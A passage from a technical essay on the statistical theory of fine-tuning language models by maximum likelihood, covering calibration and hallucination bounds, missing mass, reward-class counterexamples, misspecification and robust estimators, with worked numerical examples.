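The bounds are weak for a badly calibrated model, so their relevance depends on whether training produces calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising log-loss does. In the version without prompts, they take every response whose probability under the model exceeds a fixed threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the average log-loss changes at a rate equal to the probability the model gives this set of responses minus the probability real text gives it. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has no miscalibration of this kind, provided its model class includes the slightly rescaled versions. The argument applies equally to fine-tuning, which minimises the same loss on different data, though a fact then counts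 as unseen only if it was also missing from pretraining.

Low log-loss alone does not make a model hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log-loss rises by at most log 100, about 4.6 per document, which is small compared with the total log-loss of a long document. The model is useless and badly calibrated, but it shows that the theorems need the assumption of calibration.

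Developers can also give up calibration after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, because a system that answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no errors. They also point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This support is only indirect, because the measurements cover calibration on four options rather than on everything a model might write.

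Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model with any innovation hallucinates with high probability, calibrated or not, because unseen statements are almost all false and nothing distinguishes the true ones. For arbitrary facts, the remedy is to avoid asserting anything new.

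Das and Srivastava also consider the case where unseen factoids are equally likely to be true but may differ in expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala's bound then has a term that grows with m. In the earlier example, with a million falsehoods per truth and δ = 0.01, this term reaches 1 after about 10,000 documents and the bound becomes vacuous. Das and Srivastava show that more data can't solve the problem as long as the model still innovates, because under that condition their own bounds don't weaken as m grows.

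Kalai and Vempala also point out that "fact" has no connection with meaning in this framework. A statement is a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia never states. They say they could define truth separately without changing the results, but this would require more notation. The objection therefore affects the theorem's interpretation more than its validity.

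The premise that unseen facts are equally likely to be true is harder to defend. Kalai and Vempala concede that it may fail for facts with even a mild pattern. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns the habit can be right about lunches it has never read about. They add that real documents, which contain several related facts, might allow lower hallucination rates than the idealised documents in their analysis.

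### What repetition means in language

Missing mass is a poor guide to failure if every distinct prompt counts as a separate question. Suppose the baker's problem has 6 to 30 trays, 10 to 29 rolls per tray, 1 to 50 rolls sold and 40 different wordings, which gives a million versions. If they are equally likely, the missing mass after 10,000 demonstrations is 0.99. A lookup table would fail on nearly every newly drawn version, but a pupil who can multiply and subtract would solve them all. Longer prompts have so many more possible versions that almost none repeat exactly and their missing mass is close to 1, yet language models solve problems they have never seen.

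They can do so because they have no separate entry for each question, so every demonstration adjusts parameters that also affect the answers to other questions, especially similar ones. If every policy in the class used one procedure for all versions of the baker's problem, those versions would in effect be a single question, and the formulas above would apply to types of problem. With 1,000 equally likely types and 10,000 demonstrations, the expected missing mass is about 0.00005.

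The estimate depends heavily on how questions are grouped, and nobody knows the right grouping in advance. Questions that look similar to a person may differ for a model. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Counting letters takes only a simple rule, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to the model's limitations, including its processing of text as multi-letter tokens, rather than to a fact missing from its training data.

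The finite-class theorem does not rely on grouping, because its guarantee holds even if every test question is new. High missing mass is therefore harmless if the class is small and contains the demonstrator. It becomes dangerous when policies can agree on all the training questions and still differ elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues use this combination in a counterexample to maximum likelihood.

Similar examples help little with arbitrary facts, so the missing-mass argument still applies in full. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Knowing other people's birthdays would not have helped. Different phrasings of a fact count as one fact, and Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to each kind of fact separately. If half of all posts about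 lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles usually appear many times, so missing mass cannot explain why models make them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, since a model has to store references along with everything else it learns.

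## When the policy class is so large that many policies fit the data

If a policy class is defined only by what counts as correct, with no other assumptions about the demonstrator, policies in it can fit every training question and still differ on new ones. Suppose a developer has a short list of mark schemes, one of which is true, and knows that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. The natural class to train over then contains every policy that is always correct under at least one scheme on the list.

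### A class built from candidate rewards

Each mark scheme is a candidate reward, and the list is the *reward class*, R. Joshi and colleagues define a policy class from it:

Π_R = all policies π for which some single r in R accepts every answer that π ever gives

The true reward is in R and the demonstrator is always correct, so the demonstrator belongs to Π_R. The class is therefore well-specified, and only its size can cause maximum likelihood to fail.

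Even when every question has only two possible answers, infinitely many policies can always be correct. Suppose answer 0 is a full worked solution and answer 1 is only the final result, such as "22" for the baker's problem. Under a strict reward, only answer 0 counts as correct, so the only policy that is always correct is the one that always gives answer 0. Under a lenient reward, both answers count as correct, so every policy is always correct. There are infinitely many such policies even for a single question, because the probability of giving answer 1 can be any number from 0 to 1.

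Rounding the probabilities makes the class finite but leaves it far too large. Consider a policy that spreads its probability evenly over some set of accepted answers. On each question, it can give 0, give 1 or split evenly between them, so 100,000 questions allow 3^100,000 such policies, a number whose logarithm is about 110,000. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the finite-class theorem then limits D² to 659, which is uninformative because D² can never exceed 2. For a well-specified class with only two policies, the limit would be 0.026. The reward class has only two members, but the policy class is enormous because a policy can make a separate choice on every question.

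### What the MLE does on seen and unseen questions

In Π_R, a policy's answer to one question doesn't constrain its answer to another, except that a single reward must accept them all. Maximum likelihood therefore fits each training question separately. Every MLE matches the frequencies of the demonstrated answers to each question, as with "calculate" and "determine" earlier. When a question appears only once, this means putting all the probability on its one demonstrated answer.

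The likelihood doesn't depend on how a policy answers unseen questions, so the only constraint there is that the policy belongs to the class. Call a candidate reward *consistent* if it accepts every demonstrated answer. The true reward is always consistent, and others may be too. On unseen questions, an MLE may follow any distribution over the answers that a consistent reward accepts, as long as the reward is the same for every question. For example, suppose one candidate reward accepts only metric units, another accepts only imperial units, and the demonstrations include no measurements. An MLE may then use metric units everywhere or imperial units everywhere, but it may not mix them.

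Joshi and colleagues conclude that on unseen questions, maximum likelihood over this class does no better than picking any consistent reward and giving answers it accepts. That would be enough for ordinary classification with a small class. If each candidate accepts exactly one answer per question, a candidate that is wrong on 1% of questions contradicts each new demonstration with probability 1%. Its chance of remaining consistent with 1,000 demonstrations is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

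The argument fails when a candidate reward can accept several answers, because correct demonstrations can't rule out a reward that is too lenient. Such a reward accepts every answer the true reward accepts, so only an answer labelled as wrong could contradict it, and demonstrations don't include any. A reward that is only too strict also fits the data until the demonstrator gives an answer it rejects, but it does no harm in the meantime because every answer it accepts is correct.

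### A perfect fit with 1% accuracy

Joshi and colleagues use this gap to construct a counterexample with the strict and lenient rewards above. The strict reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always gives answer 0, and both rewards remain consistent with the demonstrations however many the learner collects.

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations are drawn from 100,000 equally likely questions, and a policy gives answer 0 to every question in the training data and answer 1 to every other question. The lenient reward accepts all these answers, so the policy is in Π_R. It gives each demonstrated answer probability 1, so its log-loss is zero, the minimum, and it is an MLE. The demonstrator's accuracy is 100%, but this policy is right only on questions in the training data, which covers at most 1,000 of the 100,000. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1%, and 0.995% on average because a few questions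 come up twice.

The general theorem applies to any number of demonstrations m and any accuracy ε > 0. If there are at least m/ε equally likely questions, some MLE has accuracy at most ε.

Under the theorem, for any given number of demonstrations, there is a set of questions large enough that maximum likelihood can fail. If the set stays at 100,000 questions while the number of demonstrations grows, the same bad policy improves, because its accuracy equals the share of questions seen. That share is 63% on average after 100,000 demonstrations and 99.995% after a million. More data eventually fixes this failure, but it could not fix the failure of the sloppy and narrow policies, where the class excluded the demonstrator.

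### Some maximisers fail and others succeed

The theorem proves that at least one MLE fails, whereas the finite-class guarantee holds for every MLE. An obvious objection to the counterexample is that nobody would build a training procedure that answers correctly on the training questions and deliberately switches to the other answer elsewhere, since always answering 0 also has zero log-loss and is right everywhere.

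How much this matters depends on how training chooses among the policies that maximise the likelihood. The table compares three ways of choosing when all 1,000 demonstrations show answer 0.

| Choice among the maximisers | Answer to unseen questions | Accuracy if the strict reward is true | Accuracy if the lenient reward is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Always 1 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Uniform over the answers that the lenient reward accepts | 0 or 1, with equal probability | 50.5% | 100% |
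| The answer that every consistent reward accepts | Always 0 | 100% | 100% |

The uniform choice does tolerably well only because there are two possible answers. If the lenient reward accepted 1,000 answers to each question and only one were right, the uniform choice would have an accuracy of 1.1%, hardly better than the adversarial one. Almost every string of text is a wrong answer to a maths problem, so a maximiser can fail without being chosen adversarially, and something has to steer it towards the right answers.

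Statisticians knew of a similar gap in ordinary classification, where each question has exactly one right answer. An empirical risk minimiser picks a rule with the fewest errors on the training data. In yes-or-no classification, all such learners do about equally well. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, showed that with many possible labels, one such learner may learn quickly while another never learns.

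In their example, each rule corresponds to a set of questions. The rule labels questions in the set with the set's name and all others with a star. Suppose the true rule gives every question a star, so the training data contain only stars. A bad learner picks the rule whose set contains all the questions it has not seen. This rule fits the data perfectly but is wrong on every new question, just like the adversarial MLE. A good learner picks the all-star rule unless a set's name appears in the data, in which case it picks that set's rule. The good learner needs only (1/ε) × log(1/δ) demonstrations, which is 300 for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, no matter how many questions there are. The bad learner needs a number proportional to the number of questions, so it never learns if there are infinitely many.

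Daniely and colleagues attribute the difference to how many rules a learner might return for a given true rule. The good learner returns only the true rule or the all-star rule, so the data have to eliminate at most one wrong rule. The bad learner may return a different rule for each training set. As a rough principle, they propose that a good learner of this kind should choose among few rules for each true rule. In Joshi and colleagues' counterexample, a learner that always chooses the answer both rewards accept satisfies this principle, because it returns the same policy whatever the training questions were.

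A guarantee for a whole family of learners usually has to hold for the worst member, and *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) defines it this way for empirical risk minimisers. Maximum likelihood over Π_R fails by that standard. The standard is fair for the claim that any policy that maximises the likelihood is good enough, but a developer who uses one particular training procedure is making a narrower claim.

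### When the consistent rewards share no answer

The best choice in the table requires an answer that every consistent reward accepts, and there may be none. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. One candidate reward accepts 2 and 3 on every question. Each of the others accepts 1 and either 2 or 3 on every question, and the choice between 2 and 3 varies arbitrarily from question to question. The demonstrator never gives answer 1.

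The training data are then a patternless mixture of 2s and 3s, which is equally compatible with both kinds of reward. On an unseen question, answer 1 is right under the second kind of reward and wrong under the exceptional one. Answers 2 and 3 are each right half the time under the second kind and always right under the exceptional one. A learner that gives answer 1 with probability p and otherwise guesses between 2 and 3 therefore has accuracy (1 + p)/2 under the second kind and 1 − p under the exceptional one. Its worst-case accuracy is highest at p = 1/3, where it is two-thirds. No method that learns from these demonstrations alone can guarantee more on unseen questions, including any rule for choosing among maximisers.

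Hanneke and colleagues prove a general result that explains the example. Suppose there are finitely many possible answers and each question has at most ℓ correct ones. A reward class is then learnable from perfect demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its rewards are learnable from the full set of accepted answers to each training question. The overlaps matter because when every demonstration lies in the overlap of several rewards, the learner cannot tell those rewards apart and has to satisfy all of them. In the example, an overlap contains one arbitrary choice of 2 or 3 for each question, and no learner can predict that choice for a new question.

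That reward class is very large, with about 2^q members for q questions. Small reward classes are easier. Joshi and colleagues give a rule, different from maximum likelihood, that learns any finite reward class with error of order log |R|/m when the demonstrator is always right. For such classes, the failure in the counterexample is therefore caused by how the learner chooses, not by the demonstrations.

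### Shared parameters

The simplest policy class in which questions share parameters has a single parameter θ, and each policy answers 1 with probability θ on every question. If all 1,000 demonstrations show answer 0, the likelihood is (1 − θ)^1000. Its only maximum is at θ = 0, where the policy answers every question correctly. A single demonstration would have been enough to find this maximum. Stopping slightly short of it does little harm, because an average log-loss of 0.01 means that θ is about 1%.

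However, the class now excludes most of the demonstrators that the lenient reward would allow, such as one who gives full solutions to problems about money and only the results for all others. Using a separate θ for each type of question would include them again, but the ambiguity would then return for any type that is absent from the training data.

Real networks are more flexible than either version, and they may be able to represent both the good and the bad policies. Even so, shared parameters can affect which one training finds. Let a model give answer 0 to question x with probability

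1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b_x

Here a is a number shared by all questions, and b_x is a number specific to question x. This class includes policies arbitrarily close to the adversarial MLE, because the numbers b_x can produce any pattern across questions.

Gradient descent starts with every parameter at zero, so that each answer has probability 0.5, and trains on 1,000 different questions whose demonstrated answer is 0. At each step, a demonstration adds the same amount to a and to its own b_x. All 1,000 demonstrations add to a but only one adds to each b_x, so a stays 1,000 times as large as each b_x. When the probability of answer 0 on the training questions reaches 99%, a + b_x is 4.595 and a alone is 4.590. On unseen questions b_x is still zero, so the model gives answer 0 with probability 99.0% on those too.

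This result comes from the training procedure, not the likelihood. If the developer divides the step size for a by 1,000, a and b_x grow equally, and the unseen questions have reached only 91% by the time the training questions reach 99%. If the developer fixes a at zero, the unseen questions stay at 50%. The policy class and the fit to the training data are practically the same in all three cases.

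### Early stopping and the pretrained model

Early stopping means ending training before the log-loss reaches its minimum. If each question has its own parameters, this cannot help on unseen questions, because no training step changes their answers. In the model with the shared parameter a, early stopping does harm, because stopping when the training questions reach 80% leaves the unseen ones at about 80% too. Early stopping can help when the starting model is already good and further steps would spoil its answers to other questions, because it keeps the model close to where it started.

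A developer could also keep the policy close to the pretrained model directly, by choosing the maximiser with the smallest KL divergence from that model. Over the full class Π_R of the counterexample, this policy copies the demonstrations on seen questions and leaves the pretrained model's answers unchanged on all others. If the pretrained model is right 70% of the time, the fine-tuned model will be right about 70.3% of the time. This rules out a collapse to 1%, but all the ability on new questions comes from pretraining. For fine-tuning to improve answers to new questions, the demonstrations have to affect parameters that the model also uses to answer those questions.

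Joshi and colleagues leave open how much later success depends on knowledge from pretraining. Their theorem does not model this knowledge, since Π_R treats all the maximisers alike and has no starting point.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection that real training avoids the bad maximisers would be decisive if someone proved it for a realistic training procedure. The proof would have to show that a given architecture, starting model and optimiser select a policy that does well on unseen questions, for any reward in the class and any demonstrator who is always right. In terms of the finite-class theorem, it would have to show that training effectively searches a small set of policies that contains a good one. Measurements of trained models can support the objection for the models and tasks measured, but they cannot establish it for all rewards.

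Held-out demonstrations make the objection stronger in practice. The adversarial MLE gives probability 0 to the demonstrated answer on every unseen question, so one fresh demonstration has at least a 99% chance of exposing it by making its held-out log-loss infinite. Ordinary validation would therefore catch this failure, even though it missed the sloppy policy in the earlier example. But validation can only choose among the policies that training produces, and it can also reject a harmless one. If the lenient reward is the true one, a policy that switches to answer 1 on unseen questions is always right, yet its held-out log-loss is also infinite.

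Part of the counterexample still holds despite the objection. A low training loss is not evidence that the model will answer new questions well when the policy class is this large, and a small reward class does not make maximum likelihood safe. An argument that fine-tuning will generalise has to rely on something besides the likelihood, such as shared parameters or a good starting model, and is only as strong as the evidence for that additional factor.

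### Why cloning can be impossible

In the counterexample, the learner could easily have cloned the demonstrator by always giving answer 0. But in the earlier example, where all answers are correct and a learner can achieve perfect value without data, no method can clone every demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues also show how far off a learner must be.

Suppose there are m demonstrations, 2m equally likely questions, and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The demonstrator has one fixed answer to each question, chosen beforehand by an independent fair coin flip. After m demonstrations, at least half the questions are unseen, and the data contain no information about the demonstrator's answers to them. If the learner gives answer 1 with probability p on an unseen question, its total variation distance from the demonstrator on that question is p if the demonstrator's answer is 0, and 1 − p if it is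 1. Both answers are equally likely, so the expected distance is 1/2 for any p. Since at least half the questions are unseen, the expected distance averaged over all questions is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

This is an average over coin flips, so any learning method must do at least this badly on some fixed demonstrator. No method can therefore guarantee an average distance below 1/4 for every demonstrator. The actual bound is somewhat higher because some questions repeat. With 1,000 demonstrations and 2,000 questions, about 61% of the questions remain unseen and the average distance is at least 0.30. With far more questions than demonstrations, the bound approaches 0.5, the distance a learner gets by splitting its probability evenly without looking at any data.

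Measuring the error differently does not remove the lower bound of 1/4. The Hellinger distance is never smaller than total variation, so the bound applies to it too. The KL divergence from the demonstrator to the learned policy is also at least 1/4 on average in the worst case. The KL divergence in the reverse direction is infinite for some demonstrator, because the learned policy gives positive probability to an answer that this demonstrator never gives.

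The result is consistent with the finite-class theorem. There are 2^(2m) such demonstrators, so log |Π| is about 1.39m and grows in proportion to the data. Even the sharper form of the theorem then gives an upper bound on D² of about 2.8 for every m, which is uninformative because D² cannot exceed 2.

In the theorem, as in the counterexample, the number of questions grows with the number of demonstrations. If the set were fixed at 2,000 questions, a learner could copy almost all the answers after 10,000 demonstrations. The coin flips are also a worst case. Real demonstrators have habits, such as multiplying first or writing short sentences, that a learner can pick up from some questions and reproduce on others. The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary demonstrators, but cloning may still work for those whose choices follow a pattern. Even a demonstrator with strong habits may make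 some wording choices that follow no pattern, and a learner cannot predict those on new questions.

Here, a learner that fails to clone the demonstrator loses no value. Joshi and colleagues infer that any method that works for every small reward class must achieve its value without matching the demonstrator's distribution.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, give a simple case with an imperfect demonstrator. A question has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer, and wants to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, has to find out which answer is slightly more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may return two answers and gets credit for the better one can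 return both and always be right, without estimating the demonstrator's distribution. This second learner has an easier task because it gets two attempts, while the demonstrator gets one.

Recovering the true reward, like cloning the demonstrator, can be both impossible and unnecessary. In the counterexample with strict and lenient rewards, no number of demonstrations showing answer 0 can establish whether answer 1 is also acceptable. A learner can still succeed by always giving answer 0, which is acceptable under both rewards.

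## When the demonstrator lies outside the policy class

When the policy class is misspecified, maximum likelihood can pick a bad policy even if the class is small and every test question appears in the training data. The proof of the finite-class guarantee relied on the MLE fitting the data at least as well as the demonstrator, which may not be true if the demonstrator is outside the class.

### The policy that maximum likelihood approaches

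With unlimited data, minimising the log-loss also minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator. If the class is finite and exactly one policy in it has the smallest divergence, the MLE therefore eventually settles on that policy, which statisticians call the *KL projection* of the demonstrator onto the class.

Classes with continuous parameters need extra conditions. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation and cite Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) for the rigorous version. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends Andersen's 1970 results on conditional maximum likelihood to misspecified models. Conditional models predict one thing given another, as a policy predicts answers given questions.

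The KL projection is often harmless. Suppose half of all problems are about money. The demonstrator multiplies on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, and otherwise counts trays. Each policy in the class multiplies with the same probability θ on every problem. The projection is the average, θ = 0.6, and after 10,000 demonstrations the MLE is within 0.01 of it with about 95% probability. Every policy in the class gets full marks because both methods are correct, even though none reproduces the demonstrator.

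The Stanford notes also show that the MLE's typical distance from the projection shrinks like 1/√m, as it does in a well-specified class, so more data makes the estimate more precise whether or not the projection is a good policy. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) reports that Bayesian methods, which weigh all the policies instead of picking one, converge to the same projection, the KL minimiser, under suitable conditions.

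### How a rare answer can decide the choice

The KL projection can be a poor choice because log-loss has no upper limit. In the earlier example of the narrow and sloppy policies, the rare answer was correct, but the same problem arises when it is a mistake. Suppose a question has one correct answer, a, and the demonstrator mistakenly answers b 1% of the time. The class contains only two policies, P and Q.

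| | Probability of a (correct) | Probability of b (wrong) | Probability of c (wrong) | Average log-loss | Squared Hellinger distance to demonstrator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 99% |
| P | almost 1 | 10^−50 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.01 | almost 100% |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 50% |

P is more accurate than the demonstrator, but maximum likelihood with unlimited data selects Q because the loss penalises P for failing to reproduce the demonstrator's errors. Each error adds 115 to P's log-loss, so a 1% error rate adds 1.15 on average.

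Each slip adds 110.5 more to P's total log-loss than to Q's, while each correct demonstration adds 0.69 more to Q's than to P's. One slip therefore outweighs 159 correct demonstrations. Maximum likelihood selects Q with probability 63% after 100 demonstrations, 87% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

The choice also depends on differences between policies that no feasible number of samples from them would reveal. If P gave b probability 10^−30 instead of 10^−50, its log-loss would be 0.69 and maximum likelihood would select it, even though the two versions of P have practically the same Hellinger distance to the demonstrator.

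Q is 57 times as far from the demonstrator as P in squared Hellinger distance, and the ratio can be much larger. If the demonstrator makes one error in a million answers and P never does, P's expected log-loss is infinite, and the ratio exceeds 500,000. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that the MLE's distance from the demonstrator can exceed any fixed multiple of the best policy's distance.

The same problem arises when a few stray measurements contaminate a dataset. Suppose 99% of measurements follow a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other 1% follow the same curve centred at 1,000. If the model class contains only single bell curves with standard deviation 1, the maximum-likelihood centre approaches the overall average of 10, where there are almost no measurements. The closest curve in Hellinger distance is centred almost exactly at 0. *Robust Universal Inference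 For Misspecified Models* (2023) uses this kind of contamination to argue that the KL projection can be an undesirable target, and that the closest distribution in Hellinger or total variation distance is a more reasonable one. In fine-tuning, the stray measurements might be answers that a faulty script attached to the wrong questions.

### One question and two mark schemes

Misspecification can make maximum likelihood fail even when the demonstrator never errs. The policy class Π_R was too large because it allowed every distribution over accepted answers. A natural remedy is to keep only one policy per candidate reward, the one that spreads its probability evenly over the answers that reward accepts. The resulting class is no larger than the reward class, but it excludes any demonstrator who prefers some correct answers to others.

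Joshi and colleagues prove that this remedy can fail as badly as the original class. For an accuracy limit of 1%, their construction uses one question, 200 possible answers and two candidate rewards. One reward accepts 100 answers, and the other, which is the true reward, accepts 101. They have exactly one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives it.

The policy for the smaller reward gives the demonstrated answer probability 1/100, and the policy for the larger reward gives it 1/101. The smaller reward's policy is therefore the unique MLE after a single demonstration. After 1,000 demonstrations, its likelihood is about 21,000 (1.01^1000) times higher than that of the larger reward's policy. The true reward accepts only the shared answer among the MLE policy's 100 answers, so that policy's accuracy is 1%, compared with 100% for the larger reward's policy.

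There is no missing mass here, because there is only one question and every demonstration answers it. More data does not help, since the factor of 21,000 grows to about 440 million after 2,000 demonstrations. For any accuracy ε above zero, Joshi and colleagues construct a question with 2/ε possible answers (rounding 1/ε up before doubling if necessary) on which the MLE's accuracy is at most ε.

Maximum likelihood prefers the smaller set because the demonstrator has a favourite answer and no policy in the class allows for that, so the demonstrator's habit counts as evidence about which answers are correct. This preference would be sensible if the demonstrator chose evenly among the accepted answers. Under the larger reward, such a demonstrator would give an answer outside the smaller set 99% of the time, so 1,000 repetitions of the shared answer would be overwhelming evidence for the smaller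 reward.

### The overlap guarantee

Although the MLE can be wrong 99% of the time here, it does give some probability to a correct answer. Let κ be the largest number of answers that any candidate reward accepts for any question. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is always right and

m ≥ (log |R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of questions. For a million candidate rewards with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 1,700 demonstrations.

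The policy for the true reward gives every demonstration positive probability. Any MLE must do so too, so its reward is consistent with the demonstrations. Suppose that, on more than a fraction ε of questions, a candidate reward accepts none of the correct answers. Each demonstration contradicts it with probability above ε, so it remains consistent after m demonstrations with probability at most exp(−εm). Adding these probabilities over all such candidates shows that probably none of them remains consistent. A consistent reward therefore accepts at least one correct answer on nearly every question, and its policy gives that answer a probability of at least 1/κ.

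In the example with two mark schemes, κ is 101 and the guarantee is 0.99%, so it can hardly be improved. The guarantee is much weaker for longer answers. If an essay has 20 places where either of two words would do, it has more than a million acceptable versions, and 1/κ is below one in a million.

A model that answers correctly with probability 1% could still be useful if the developer can check answers, because a hundred independent samples would include at least one correct answer 63% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that feedback on generated answers might turn this overlap with correct answers into a good policy, but they leave open how much feedback it would take.

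### Bounds that allow for misspecification

The finite-class theorem has a version that does not require the class to contain the demonstrator. In Joshi and colleagues' statement of it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m + 2 log(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the smallest chi-squared divergence from the demonstrator to any policy in the class. More data reduces only the first term.

1 + χ² equals the sum of p²/q over answers, where p is the demonstrator's probability and q is the policy's. In the example with two mark schemes, the demonstrator gives the shared answer with probability 1 and the closer policy gives it with probability 1/100, so 1 + χ² is 100. The second term is then 2 log 100, or about 9.2. Since D² is at most 2, the bound is vacuous for any amount of data.

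The bound is almost as uninformative for P and Q. The value of 1 + χ² is about 10^46 for P and 1.97 for Q, so Q, the bad policy, determines the second term, which is 1.36. The general limit on lost value is the square root of that term, 1.16, but no policy can lose more than 1.

The term is small only when some policy comes close to the demonstrator on rare answers as well as common ones. If the demonstrator errs 1% of the time, a policy that errs 1.5% of the time adds only 0.003 to the bound. A policy that errs 0.01% of the time adds 1.37, even though it is more accurate than the demonstrator and its D² is only 0.008.

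KL divergence gives a better bound when data is unlimited. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence, and the MLE has the smallest KL divergence in the class, so its D² is at most the KL divergence from the demonstrator to any policy in the class. For the policy that slips 0.01% of the time, the bound is 0.036 instead of 1.37. *Regularized DeepIV with Model Selection* (2024) proves, under additional conditions, that with finite data D² is at most a constant times the sum of the smallest KL divergence and a statistical term.

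### Flexible models

One objection to these examples is that a class of two policies is unrealistically small. A large language model can easily learn to give one answer 99% of the time and another 1%, so its class may come very close to containing the demonstrator. If some setting of the parameters has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the demonstrator, the KL bound limits the MLE's D² to at most 0.01 with unlimited data. The model's accuracy is then at most one percentage point below the demonstrator's if the demonstrator is always right, and at most ten points below if not.

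This is a good reply when the divergence is that small, but the divergence must be measured over the whole answer. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which makes the bound vacuous.

A developer usually cannot use the loss curve to check the divergence, because the log-loss also includes the demonstrator's entropy, which is unknown. A log-loss of 0.73 could come from Q or from a perfect copy of a demonstrator who chooses between two correct answers and varies the wording a little. Collecting many demonstrations for the same question would help separate the two cases. A developer who trains one model on another's output can compute the divergence directly if the teacher's probabilities are available.

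Enlarging the class to bring it nearer to the demonstrator also increases the number of policies that fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. Adding parameters does not help if the model lacks information that the demonstrator's choice depended on. Rohatgi and colleagues mention learned policies that take only the current state as input when the expert's action depends on the full history. A language model has a similar problem if its context window cuts off the start of a document that the demonstrator read in full.

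The softmax function, which language models use to convert scores into probabilities, limits the damage but does not prevent it. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the scores lie between −20 and 20 and there are 100,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 4 × 10^−23, so P's 10^−50 would be impossible for a one-token answer. But if the demonstrator slips 2% of the time, a policy that gives b the minimum probability still has a log-loss of about 1.03. A policy that matches the slips and otherwise splits almost evenly between a and c has a log-loss of 0.76, so maximum likelihood again selects it over the first.

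For one-token answers, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the MLE's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is at most of order (log W)/δ times the best policy's, plus a statistical term. Here W is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for a token to that of any policy in the class. With the scores above, log W is at most about 51.

The division by δ reflects a real risk. Suppose the demonstrator slips only 0.05% of the time. Then P, in its original form, is the KL projection, and maximum likelihood would select it with unlimited data. But a sample of 100 demonstrations has about a 5% chance of containing at least one slip, and one slip is enough to make Q the MLE.

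### Greedy decoding

So far, the model has sampled its answers. Greedy decoding picks the most probable answer instead, or in practice the most probable token at each step. Q assigns probability 0.5 to a and only 0.49 to c, so greedy decoding would fix its errors by making it always answer a.

Whether greedy decoding helps depends on the exact numbers. A policy that gives a, b and c probabilities 0.45, 0.01 and 0.54 has a log-loss of 0.84, so maximum likelihood still selects it over P. Greedy decoding would then answer c every time, reducing accuracy from 45% under sampling to zero. In the example with two mark schemes, the MLE gives 100 answers equal probability and only one is correct, so whether greedy decoding picks it depends on how the software breaks ties.

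A low enough log-loss guarantees that greedy decoding returns the demonstrated answer. If the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a question and the policy's log-loss on that question is below log 2, or 0.69, that answer has a probability above one half and is therefore the most probable. Long answers rarely meet this condition. If the demonstrator chooses at random between two equally good words in 20 places, even a policy that matches it exactly has an average log-loss of 13.9.

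Greedy decoding can also do worse than sampling when there are many correct answers. A policy might spread 60% of its probability evenly over 100 correct answers, giving each 0.6%, while the most likely wrong answer has 2%. Sampling would be right 60% of the time, but choosing the most probable answer would always be wrong.

### Estimators that tolerate misspecification

Some estimators avoid the failure with P and Q by limiting how much a single demonstration can count. Baraud and Birgé (2016), in *Rho-estimators revisited*, develop one called the ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt to imitation learning. For each policy π, it finds the rival π′ in the class that gives the largest value of

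sum over demonstrations of τ(π(y given x) / π′(y given x)), where τ(u) = (1 − √u) / (1 + √u)

The method then selects the policy that minimizes this largest value. τ always lies between −1 and 1. If it were instead minus the logarithm, which is unbounded, the rival would not affect the choice of π, and the method would reduce to maximum likelihood.

In the comparison with Q, each correct demonstration lowers P's score by 0.17 and each slip raises it by almost exactly 1. A slip now outweighs about six correct demonstrations instead of 159. With 1% slips, P's average score against Q is −0.16 and Q's against P is +0.16, so the ρ-estimator selects P.

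Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy's squared Hellinger distance to the demonstrator is at most a constant times

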